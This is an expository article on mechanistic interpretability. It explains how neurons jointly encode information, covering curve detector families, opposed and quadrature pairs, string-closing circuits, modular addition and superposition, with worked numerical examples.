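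The example above is roughly realistic for two neighbouring units. Ten units spread over 360° are 36° apart on average. Some photographs that brought one of these units, 3b:379, close to its firing threshold showed curves about 45° from its preferred orientation, and curves further away tended to inhibit it. If A and B behaved the same way, they would fire together only for curves between about −5° and 45°. The ratio would be useful within that 50° range, and curves outside it would need another pair.

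Photographs aren't labelled with orientation or curvature, and researchers can change a photograph in only a few ways. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew artificial curves, varied both properties, and displayed a unit's activations as a heatmap. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The strongest responses came from curves with about the same orientation and curvature as the image that feature visualization had produced for the unit. Changing the colour and brightness made little difference.

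The heatmaps also show why the simple formula would be only approximate here. Each unit responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. The researchers explain that a tight curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains them all. The tuning width σ therefore depends on the stimulus, and several orientations are often present at once. The heatmaps had fine streaks too, where a barely perceptible change in the drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so a pair of these units is unlikely to give an angle to within a fraction of a degree.

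A radial tuning curve shows the whole family more compactly. The direction from the centre of the plot is the orientation of the curve, and the distance from the centre is the activation, so each unit forms a petal that points towards its preferred orientation. For layer 3b, the petals leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. A curve whose orientation falls in a gap barely excites any of the ten units, so a ratio is least reliable there. The layer's double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly explain the gaps because they help to fill them.

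Curve units in the two preceding layers also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180° from their main range. The researchers call these responses echoes. Suppose A and B both had echoes at 30% of full strength. A curve at 200° would then produce the same two activations as a curve at 20° with 30% of its strength. The ratio between the activations would be the same, and because the curve's strength is unknown, the weak response would not show which curve was present. Only a unit on the other side of the circle could distinguish them. The ten units in 3b have no echoes.

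Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) found a similar second peak in people. They used the curvature after-effect, in which looking at one curved line changes how curved the next one appears. The effect was greatest when both lines had the same orientation, fell off like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 16°, and rose to a secondary peak when the lines were 180° apart. That is closer to the earlier layers than to 3b, but the comparison is loose because an after-effect depends on the whole visual system, so we can't assign it to one stage.

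Rotation tests also work for other families of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and plots their activations as an artificial image with these patterns rotates.

### What each curve detector means alone

The units in 3b have simple descriptions of their own, and the evidence for these is unusually thorough. The ratio readout could work even if A and B had no such descriptions.

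Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from one another. If the units were polysemantic, at least some of the images would probably have shown something else. Responses to photographs also fit curve detection over the whole range of activations. For 3b:379, which fires in about 11% of cases, the strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, broken or slightly rotated, and the most negative sums before the rectifier came from curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation.

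These weak activations show that the ambiguity in the worked example also occurs in real images. A weak response from 3b:379 may come from a poor curve at its preferred angle or a good curve at another angle, and a neighbouring unit's response can help distinguish the two.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. These categories matched different ranges of activation well. However, because strong activations are so rare, most of the images he would call curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors. When they weighted each range of activations by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to curves that Cammarata missed and to noisy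 images. Some of his "unrelated" images did contain faint curves, but the 55% figure alone would not rule out a secondary function.

In a separate test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights to work out how the network builds its curve detectors, then set the weights of a small artificial network by hand to do the same. Over a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made units responded to artificial curves approximately as the natural ones do. This match is strong evidence against a hidden second function, at least for stimuli of this kind, since the hand-made units contain only what the researchers understood about curve detection.

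This family can be explained both unit by unit and jointly, since each unit has an accurate label and comparing neighbours gives a more precise angle than any one label does. A unit-by-unit explanation works far less well for the gaps.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors among the directions that sparse autoencoders find in the same network. She tested them with the same kind of artificial curves that Cammarata and colleagues used. Some had almost the same tuning as the known neurons. Others preferred orientations in the gaps and had radial tuning curves much like those of the ten neurons. The layer still represented these orientations, using combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron.

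Neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors, responds to curves in two orientations, and a second unit that responds to only one of them can distinguish between them. Gorton found that neuron 359 contributes mainly to three learned directions. One responds to the curve on the left, one to the curve on the right, and the third to both, as the neuron does.

She suspected that the third direction was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a higher sparsity penalty on activity in the learned directions. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions increased. A higher penalty normally pushes activations down, so the increase suggests that the autoencoder had been dividing each curve between a single-curve direction and the double-curve one, and stopped when the penalty for doing so became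 too high.

That supports Gorton's reading, but it shows only which description best fits an autoencoder's training objective, and the network may still use the double-curve combination for something. The result also covers only one neuron and three autoencoders. Gorton calls her paper a very early report. She expects its examples to be representative but does not attempt a systematic survey.

Another reason for caution about directions that fill gaps is that a detector between two neurons may be just another way of reading those neurons. The autoencoder computes each learned direction's activation with a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, which can produce new peaks from old ones. In the worked example with c = 1, ReLU(a + b − 1.14) is zero for curves outside the range from about 0° to 40° and highest at 20°, although no unit prefers 20°. This objection is weaker for the widest gaps, where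 the neighbouring curve detectors hardly respond and other neurons must supply the information.

Gorton's original autoencoders for 3b covered only one branch of the layer, the group of units that use 5×5 filters, because she expected each feature to stay within a branch. She later trained autoencoders on the whole layer and found that many features seem to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. The missing detectors therefore probably involve more neurons than her first analysis included.

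### Many detectors or one loop

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the same kind of family in vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and inspected thousands of the resulting directions by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and whose radial tuning curves together cover the circle. These detectors are learned directions rather than single units, as one would expect in a residual stream, where individual coordinates have little meaning.

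In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, question whether we should count separate detectors at all. Rotating a curve through 360° returns it to its starting orientation, so the activations it causes trace a closed loop. They treat this loop as a single feature whose value is the curve's orientation, and regard both the neurons and Gorton's directions as fragments of it.

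To recover the loop, they replaced the separate directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions. Each block switches on or off as a whole, but the values inside an active block can vary freely. With 16 directions per block, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. A standard sparse autoencoder is penalized for each direction it uses, so it tends to cover a loop with many directions that are each active on a short stretch.

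Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by some of the same researchers, uses the term "shattering" for the extreme version of this, where every point on a curved structure has its own direction. At the other extreme, a few shared directions act as coordinates for the entire structure. In real networks, the researchers observe an intermediate case they call "dilution", where each direction covers a region and the regions partly overlap. For example, a structure for temperature has a direction for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Units A and B also cover partly overlapping regions, so reading such directions one at a time has the same weakness as reading A without B.

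Fel and colleagues also measured the shape of the loop. They split the block's response to a rotating curve into harmonics, which complete one, two, three or more cycles per full turn. The first three carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To check whether noise could produce the second and third, they replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal energy and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each, so noise can't account for the original 18% and 12%.

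Ordinary bell-shaped tuning could also produce these harmonics. A family of units with identical Gaussian tuning curves of width σ = 20° would have 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of its variance in the first four harmonics, whatever orientations the units prefer. Fel and colleagues measured 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% in the network's raw response to curves, before the block processes it. The close agreement is partly luck, because the 20° width was only assumed for the worked example, but any family of fairly narrow tuning curves has substantial higher harmonics. The harmonics are therefore compatible with the loop but aren't evidence for it over a row of overlapping detectors, because the two describe the same activations.

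Fel and colleagues argue that the multiple directions are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. This is convincing for Gorton's directions, because their number depends partly on the size of the autoencoder and its penalty. It is less convincing for the ten neurons, which InceptionV1 developed while learning to classify photographs, with no penalty for using several neurons per curve. These neurons have separate ranges, and the next layer has a separate weight for each.

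## Pairs that carry a sign or an angle

Each of the ten curve detectors responds to its own range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. Two units can similarly encode a signed quantity, with one responding to positive values and the other to negative values.

### Opposed pairs

A rectified unit is silent for half the range of a signed quantity. Let z be the amount by which the left side of a small image patch is brighter than the right side. A unit that computes ReLU(z) outputs 3 when z = 3 and 0 when z = −2. It would also output 0 for a patch with no edge at all. A second unit with every weight reversed computes ReLU(−z), and outputs 0 and 2 for the same two patches. Subtracting one from the other recovers the original quantity:

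z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

Subtracting the second output from the first gives 3 − 0 = 3 for z = 3, and 0 − 2 = −2 for z = −2. Adding the two outputs gives |z|, the strength of the edge whichever side is brighter. The difference and the sum are both directions, so the next layer can compute either in one step.

The two units are never active together, so every input lies on one of the axes of the activation plane. Their correlation is weaker than one might expect. If z follows a bell curve centred on zero, z and −z have a correlation of −1, but the two rectified outputs have a correlation of only about −0.47. A moderate negative correlation can therefore hide an exact opposition. (The anti-correlated grating units in conv2d2 are not exact opposites, because both can be well below zero for the same image.)

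Labelling the two units separately, as "brighter on the left" and "brighter on the right", would be correct but would leave out that both measure the same quantity on the same scale.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) noticed that training alone produces such pairs. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, for each filter (the set of weights that defines a channel) in AlexNet, an early image classifier, they looked for the filter in the same layer closest to its negative. In the early layers, the matches were much closer than random filters would give. Many filters had a partner of opposite phase, with the same stripes but light and dark exchanged. The effect faded in deeper layers. They concluded that the network was learning the same filter twice, and designed the concatenated ReLU, an activation function that outputs both ReLU(z)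 and ReLU(−z) for each filter.

Biological neurons are under a tighter constraint. They can't fire at a negative rate, and under Dale's law each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, built networks from "on-off" units that obey both rules. Each unit takes two non-negative inputs, x1 and x2, and forms the difference d = x1 − x2. It has two outputs:

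y⁺ = max(d − θ, 0)

y⁻ = max(−d − θ, 0)

where θ is a threshold of zero or more. With θ = 0.5, inputs of 5 and 2 give outputs of 2.5 and 0, while inputs of 2 and 4 give 0 and 1.5. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction leaves both outputs silent. The experiments used θ = 0, which makes the outputs an exact opposed pair.

All connections between layers are excitatory, but an output can still reduce the difference in a later unit by exciting that unit's x2 input. The network also represents its learning signals in pairs, with one group of neurons raising a connection's strength and another lowering it. Abel and Ullman prove that the resulting changes equal those of backpropagation, the standard training method, if the forward and feedback connections match.

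On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the on-off network classified 42.3% of images correctly, against 35.6% for an ordinary network with one rectified channel per on-off unit and 37.1% for one with twice as many channels. The comparison with the wider network is the most informative, because both networks have the same number of channels. The wider network could also learn twice as many independent filters, since the two outputs of an on-off unit share one difference, yet it did worse. The advantage shrank on easier tasks, to about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, and to practically nothing on handwritten digits.

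Abel and Ullman also looked at what two of the pairs had learned. In the first pair, the two outputs responded to opposite edges, so they often marked different sides of the same object. In the second, one output tended to respond to the object and the other to the background. The architecture forces the outputs to be opposed, so these examples show only which features the network learned to oppose. The evidence that networks form such pairs without this constraint comes from the AlexNet filters and is strong only for early layers.

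### One neuron for both ends of an axis

A single unit can carry a sign if its resting output is above zero. For example, ReLU(z + 5) gives 8 for z = 3, 5 for z = 0 and 3 for z = −2. This fails only when z falls below −5. However, the unit is active nearly all the time, even when z = 0.

Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, report that many neurons in visual cortex work like this. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, an intermediate visual area, from two monkeys per area while the monkeys viewed thousands of natural images. They then trained a "digital twin", a network that predicts each neuron's response to any image. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose predicted responses to new test images correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses.

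Franke and colleagues used the twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons were sparse, with strong responses to a few images and almost none to the rest. Others had graded responses that went both above and below their baseline, the firing rate for a blank grey screen. Neurons with a higher baseline tended to be graded, which makes sense because a neuron that is silent at rest cannot fire less. There is no sharp boundary between the two groups, and the researchers chose their cut-off, a skewness of 2, for convenience.

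For the graded neurons, the images that produced the lowest responses were as similar to one another as those that produced the highest. In all 168 graded V4 neurons, the images within each group were significantly more alike than randomly chosen ones. To test whether both groups mattered, the researchers placed about 200,000 images on a plane according to their similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images. Position on this plane explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of graded V4 neurons, but only 13% for sparse ones. When the researchers replaced both groups with random images, the figure for graded neurons fell to 4%. Replacing only the least activating images made the fit worse for graded neurons but hardly changed it for sparse ones.

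Both ends therefore contribute, though more than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained. Franke and colleagues saw no consistent relation between the feature that excites a neuron at one end and the feature that suppresses it at the other, and call the two "non-opponent". This makes the firing rate unlike z in the edge example, whose two ends were mirror images.

A raised baseline also introduces an ambiguity that a second neuron can resolve. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, feature P adds 15 and feature Q subtracts 15. The neuron then fires at 20 both for an image with both features and for an image with neither. A second neuron that Q excites and P does not affect would respond differently to the two images. The recordings suggest that such neurons may be common, because the features that suppress one neuron often excite another in the same area. This held even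 between animals, when the researchers used images chosen for one monkey's neurons to predict the responses of the other monkey's neurons.

Most of these results are predictions by the twins, but the monkeys actually saw 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4. Among those images, the one with the lowest predicted response tended to push graded neurons below baseline. The researchers also found graded neurons with distinct features at each end in three visual areas of mice.

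A reviewer for the journal *eLife* doubted the V4 results because the twins predicted about half the V4 neurons poorly. The reviewer also said that suppression by particular images was already known, and questioned whether the new term was a major conceptual advance. Franke and colleagues replied that they had analysed only well-predicted neurons, and that their broader claim is that neurons in an area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a shared set. Because they selected neurons this way, the first objection doesn't undermine their claims about the 205 neurons they kept, but those claims can't be extended to the other 189.

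*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same recordings, tested whether words can describe both ends of a neuron's response range. A language model used captions of each neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating images to write a short description of each group. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. In V4, pictures meant to excite drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and pictures meant to suppress drove 97.6% below the 5th. Suppression worked for only 56% of V1 neurons. These responses are again predictions by the twins. The V4 figures also include sparse neurons, whose lowest responses barely differ from baseline, so falling below the 5th percentile doesn't always mean much suppression.

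### Presence and type

The sum of an opposed pair, |z|, indicates whether there is an edge, and the difference, z, indicates which kind it is. Similarly, to close a string in Python code, a language model has to find the opening quotation mark and identify its type. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks.

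Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a small model does this. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero (in the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 is non-zero). For each task, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Closing strings required only 12 nodes (including neurons and channels) and 9 connections.

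The model's first neuron layer turns the opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, into two signals. The "quote detector" (number 985) is positive for both single and double marks. The "quote type classifier" (number 460) is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the string. Such a head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values at those positions. Here the key comes from the detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is nearly constant.

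An example with invented numbers shows why the head needs both the detector and the type classifier. Suppose the score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 0.88. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88, a strong signal for which closing mark to use. Without the detector, all 21 tokens would get the same weight, so the output would be only ±0.05 and would shrink as the string grew. The head could still find the mark without the type classifier, but it would give the same output for both types.

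Gao and colleagues found evidence of this dilution in another circuit, which determines how many brackets a list needs by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. They predicted that longer lists would weaken the signal, and the model did make mistakes on them.

The detector adds no information, because the type signal is already non-zero only at a quotation mark. But the head's key is a weighted sum, which can't turn both +1 and −1 into a positive number. The separate detector signals either type of mark in a form that the head can use.

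Gao and colleagues call 985 and 460 neurons in their text but channels of the residual stream in the caption to their diagram. The caption fits better because a residual channel can take either sign. The neurons in this model use GELU, a smooth version of the rectifier that never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron's output could not be strongly negative for single quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the circuit in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They describe its two neurons differently, with number 863 firing on double quotation marks and number 2790 on single ones.

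The two accounts fit together if the layer adds the outputs of the two neurons to make the detector and subtracts them to make the type classifier. If D is the output of neuron 863 and S that of neuron 2790, then

presence = D + S

type = D − S

A double mark with D = 4 and S = 0 gives (4, 4), and a single mark with D = 0 and S = 4 gives (4, −4). Neither paper states this, but it is consistent with the count of nine connections: two into the neurons (one each), four from the neurons to the two channels, two from the channels to the head, and one out of the head. On this reading, the model stores the information first as an opposed pair and then as presence and type, which amounts to turning the plane by 45°.

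These residual channels can have individual meanings, unlike most residual coordinates in ordinary models. Rotating the stream would replace many of the zero weights with non-zero ones, so the constraint on the weights ties features to particular channels.

The evidence for the circuit is good. The model still closes strings almost perfectly with everything else frozen, and ablating such circuits severely damaged performance across the tasks Gao and colleagues tested. In ordinary training text, the channel that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this channel as an especially clean example and chose the circuit for its apparent simplicity. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model, so these components may have other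 roles too.

Detecting a quotation mark also differs slightly from detecting that a string is open. In the task, the opening tokens always start a string, but in other code a double quotation mark can start or end one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight in this circuit to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then asked a language model for rules that predict those places, and scored the rules so that 1 means a complete account of the weight's effect. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

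### Strength and phase

An opposed pair represents a position on a line. For a position on a circle, two signed units are enough if their responses are a quarter of a cycle apart:

u = A cos φ

v = A sin φ

Here φ is the angle and A is the strength. Since cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the sum u² + v² equals A² at every angle. The ratio v/u equals tan φ and doesn't depend on A. The table shows four stimuli that give the same value of u.

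| Strength A | Angle φ | u | v | u² + v² | v/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0° | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 53° | 3 | 4 | 25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | −53° | 3 | −4 | 25 | −1.33 |
| 6 | 60° | 3 | 5.2 | 36 | 1.73 |

From u = 3 alone, we can't tell a weak stimulus at 0° from a strong one at 60°. Even if we knew that A is 5, the angle could be either 53° or −53°. Knowing v resolves both ambiguities. The ratio of u and v gives the angle only if we also know their signs, because (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same ratio but lie on opposite sides of the circle. Comparing two neighbouring units with bell-shaped tuning curves works only for angles within their shared range, whereas u and v cover the full circle.

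In vision, φ can be the phase of a grating, which is the position of its light and dark stripes. A quadrature pair is two filters with the same orientation and spacing, shifted a quarter of a cycle apart. For example, one filter may have a light stripe in the middle and the other a light-dark edge there. As a grating drifts across them, their outputs u and v rise and fall in turn, while u² + v² stays constant.

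Adelson and Bergen (1985) used this sum, which they called energy, in *Spatiotemporal Energy Models for the Perception of Motion*. Their filters extend over time as well as space, so each pair prefers one direction of movement. The same calculation became the standard model of complex cells in V1. A simple cell responds to a grating only when the stripes line up with its receptive field, but a complex cell responds to the right orientation and spacing wherever the stripes fall. The energy model reproduces this by adding the squared outputs of a quadrature pair. The complex cell's output therefore carries the strength but not the phase, which can be recovered only from the simple cells.

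The model's filters have negative outputs, which simple cells can't produce. Each signed filter therefore needs an opposed pair of cells, and the quadrature pair becomes four cells with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For a stimulus with A = 5 and φ = 53°, they output 3, 4, 0 and 0. At φ = 233° they output 0, 0, 3 and 4. The squared outputs add up to 25 both times because one cell in each opposed pair is always silent.

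Finding both the strength A and the angle φ takes at least four rectified cells. Two unknowns require two active cells at almost every angle, and each cell is silent for half the circle, so on average only n/2 of n cells are active. With three cells at 0°, 120° and 240°, for instance, only the first is active between −30° and 30°, and a change in its output could come from either the angle or the strength.

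An artificial network with rectifiers has no squaring step, but it can approximate its effect by adding the outputs of the four cells. This gives |u| + |v|, which varies between A and 1.41·A as the phase changes. With eight evenly spaced phases, the variation falls to about 8%. A unit in the next layer could therefore become nearly independent of phase by weighting enough rectified units equally.

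Franke and colleagues simulated idealised simple and complex cells as a control. The images that least activated the simple cell were shifted versions of its preferred pattern, as expected from an opposed pair. The images that least activated the complex cell had nothing in common, since any image without the right grating gives low energy. The graded V1 neurons fit neither model, because the images that suppressed them were coherent but differed from the preferred images in more than phase.

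### Neurons that add around a circle

Networks can learn phase codes for problems unrelated to images. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network represented each number as an angle at each of a handful of frequencies, where frequency is the number of times the angle goes around the circle as the number runs from 0 to 112. It then used trigonometric identities to add the angles. Most neurons' activations depended mainly on a single frequency, and neurons of the same frequency had different phases.

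A 12-hour clock shows what the phases are for. Let the numbers a and b have the angles α = 30°·a and β = 30°·b. Suppose that a neuron adds two cosines and squares the result, which is easier to follow than a rectifier:

n = [cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ)]²

where φ is now the neuron's own phase. By the standard formula for adding cosines, this equals

n = S · [1 + cos(α + β + 2φ)], with S = 2·cos²((α − β)/2)

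The neuron's output again depends on an unknown angle and an unknown strength. The angle of the answer, α + β, appears inside the cosine, and the strength, S, varies with the distance between the two numbers.

| Sum | φ = 0° | φ = 120° | φ = 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 1 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The neuron with φ = 0° outputs 1 for both sums, although the answers are 3 and 4. The three neurons together distinguish the two sums. For each possible answer c, with angle γ = 30°·c, the next layer can multiply each neuron's output by cos(γ + 2φ) and add the results. The terms that don't depend on the answer cancel across the three phases, leaving a score of 1.5·S·cos(α + β − γ). The score is highest at c = 3 for the first sum and at c = 4 for the second.

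The strength S still matters, because all three neurons are silent when it is zero. This happens when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, as in 1 + 7. Other frequencies put the same numbers at different angles, so a network can rely on those instead. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found some trained networks whose scores depend on the distance between the numbers in this way, and others whose scores don't. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed is of the second kind.

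McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that a common algorithm underlies such differences between neurons and can be seen by analysing clusters of neurons and whole networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) emphasises the spread of phases. In its account, each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels because the phases of neurons with the same frequency are balanced, as in the table. Real rectifiers produce more unwanted terms than the squared version, so more phases are needed to cancel them.

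A frequency and a phase predict most of a neuron's activation, so describing each unit separately can be very accurate here. But these separate descriptions don't give the answer to the sum, which comes from comparing neurons with different phases. The networks are also tiny and were trained on one exactly periodic task, for which a circular code is close to ideal.

### Circles made of directions

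Larger language models have circular codes too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, found that the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. With Monday at 0° and about 51.4° between days, one coordinate of the circle has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, because cos 51.4° = cos(−51.4°) ≈ 0.62. The second coordinate distinguishes them because it is positive for Tuesday and negative for Sunday.

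Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. When they changed the position of a day or month within the plane of the circle, the models' preferences moved towards the corresponding answer, so the models rely at least partly on the circle to calculate.

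These two coordinates are directions in the residual stream rather than individual neurons, and each direction can combine all 4,096 numbers in the stream. A plot of any two of those numbers would probably show no circle. The arithmetic of cosine and sine is the same as for a quadrature pair, but a researcher must first find the plane that contains the circle.

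## Features spread over a few neurons that also serve other features

A layer can use fewer neurons by having each one help encode several features, as long as no two features use exactly the same set of neurons. Every neuron is then polysemantic, so you have to look at a few of them together to tell which feature is present. If there are more features than neurons, the code is an example of superposition.

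### Six features in four neurons

Suppose that a layer has four neurons and that each feature raises the activations of two of them by 1. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the layer can hold six features, which we can name after their neurons: (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,3), (2,4) and (3,4). The next layer reads feature (i, j) by adding the two activations and subtracting a threshold of 1:

ReLU(ai + aj − 1)

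| Features present | Activations | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (2,3) | (2,4) | (3,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) and (1,3) | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) and (3,4) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only feature (1,2) is present, its reading is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The four features that share one neuron with it get 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Feature (3,4) gets −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. All six readings are correct, although neuron 1 by itself is not enough to identify which of its three features is present.

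When (1,2) and (1,3) are both present, neuron 1 receives 1 from each, and the readings for (1,4) and (2,3) are false positives. The first occurs because neuron 1 is active enough to make up for the silence of neuron 4, which is the usual weakness of a weighted sum. Taking the smaller of the two activations would remove this error but not the one for (2,3), since neurons 2 and 3 are both active. A more elaborate readout could still identify the correct features from the activations. Neuron 4 is silent, which rules out the three features that use it, and the other three can produce (2, 1, 1) in neurons 1 to 3 only if (1,2) and (1,3) each contribute 1.

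In the third case, no readout can tell which pair of features is present, because the layer has lost that information. Features (1,2) and (3,4) together turn on all six readings, four of them falsely. Features (1,3) and (2,4) together produce exactly the same activations, as do (1,4) and (2,3).

These false signals are called interference. One feature causes them in the readout of another because the two share neurons. Interference matters more when features occur together more often. If each of the six features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 2.5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in 20% of inputs, the figure is 47%. The code therefore never fails for features that can't occur together, and it suits features that rarely do.

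It also suits features that are either present or absent. If (1,2) were present at a strength of 0.4, its reading would be ReLU(0.8 − 1) = 0, so the next layer would not detect it. At a strength of 3, it would cause a false reading of 2 for each of the four features that share a neuron with it.

The number of neurons saved grows quickly with the size of the layer, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. The number of false readings also grows. When two features that share a neuron occur together, this readout would give 98 false readings instead of two.

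### Overlapping directions

Elhage and colleagues described this trade-off geometrically in 2022, drawing on older ideas from neuroscience and signal processing. In their terms, feature (1,2) moves the activations in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), and feature (1,3) moves them in the direction (1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of these directions and adding up the results gives their dot product, a measure of overlap, which is 1 here.

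The sum ai + aj is the dot product of the activations with the direction of feature (i, j). A feature therefore adds 2 to its own sum, 1 to the sum of any feature that shares a neuron with it, and 0 to the sum of any other feature. Subtracting the threshold removes a single unwanted 1. But in the third case, (1,2) and (3,4) each add 1 to the sum for feature (1,4), which brings it to 2, the same as if only (1,4) were present.

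Features at right angles have a dot product of zero and don't interfere in this way. A space with n dimensions has room for only n such directions, so some of six features encoded by four neurons must overlap. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer might store many features with little interference between any two.

To see whether a network would learn such a code, Elhage and colleagues trained small ones on artificial data. Each input x is a list of feature strengths, many of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

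x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each feature's direction, and b can subtract a threshold, as the −1 does in the pair code.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When they were rarely zero, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the rectifier never stored more features than it had dimensions.

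Two opposed features share one dimension. If their directions are +1 and −1, then h = x1 − x2, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Feature 1 at a strength of 0.8 gives h = 0.8 and readings of 0.8 and 0. Feature 2 at the same strength gives h = −0.8 and readings of 0 and 0.8. Their dot product is −1, but a negative reading does no harm because the rectifier removes it. The arrangement fails only when both features are present. If both have a strength of 0.8, then h = 0 and both disappear. (The edge detectors described earlier do the reverse, using two units to carry one signed quantity.)

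Positive dot products are a bigger problem because they can produce false readings, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also notes. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, and the network learned a slightly negative b to suppress the resulting false readings.

The networks also tended to place correlated features at right angles and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this tidy geometry was peculiar to the toy model, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The toy model also doesn't explain why a feature would use a few neurons rather than all of them, because no rectifier acts on h and its axes are therefore arbitrary. The model is about storing features, and computing with them is a harder problem.

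### Revisions to the toy model

In the toy model, interference is noise that the rectifier must remove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can also arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the correct readings. For example, if photographs of beaches usually show the sea, a "beach" feature that slightly raises the reading for "sea" will usually make that reading more accurate.

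Correlations between inputs also affect whether training produces the same arrangement of features twice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models in each of several settings and compared the angles between features across models. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the angles in one model had a correlation of only 0.17 or 0.18 with those in another. Under the strongest correlation pattern tested, this rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. Two networks may therefore mix different features in their polysemantic neurons by accident of training, but some mixtures may be predictable from the data.

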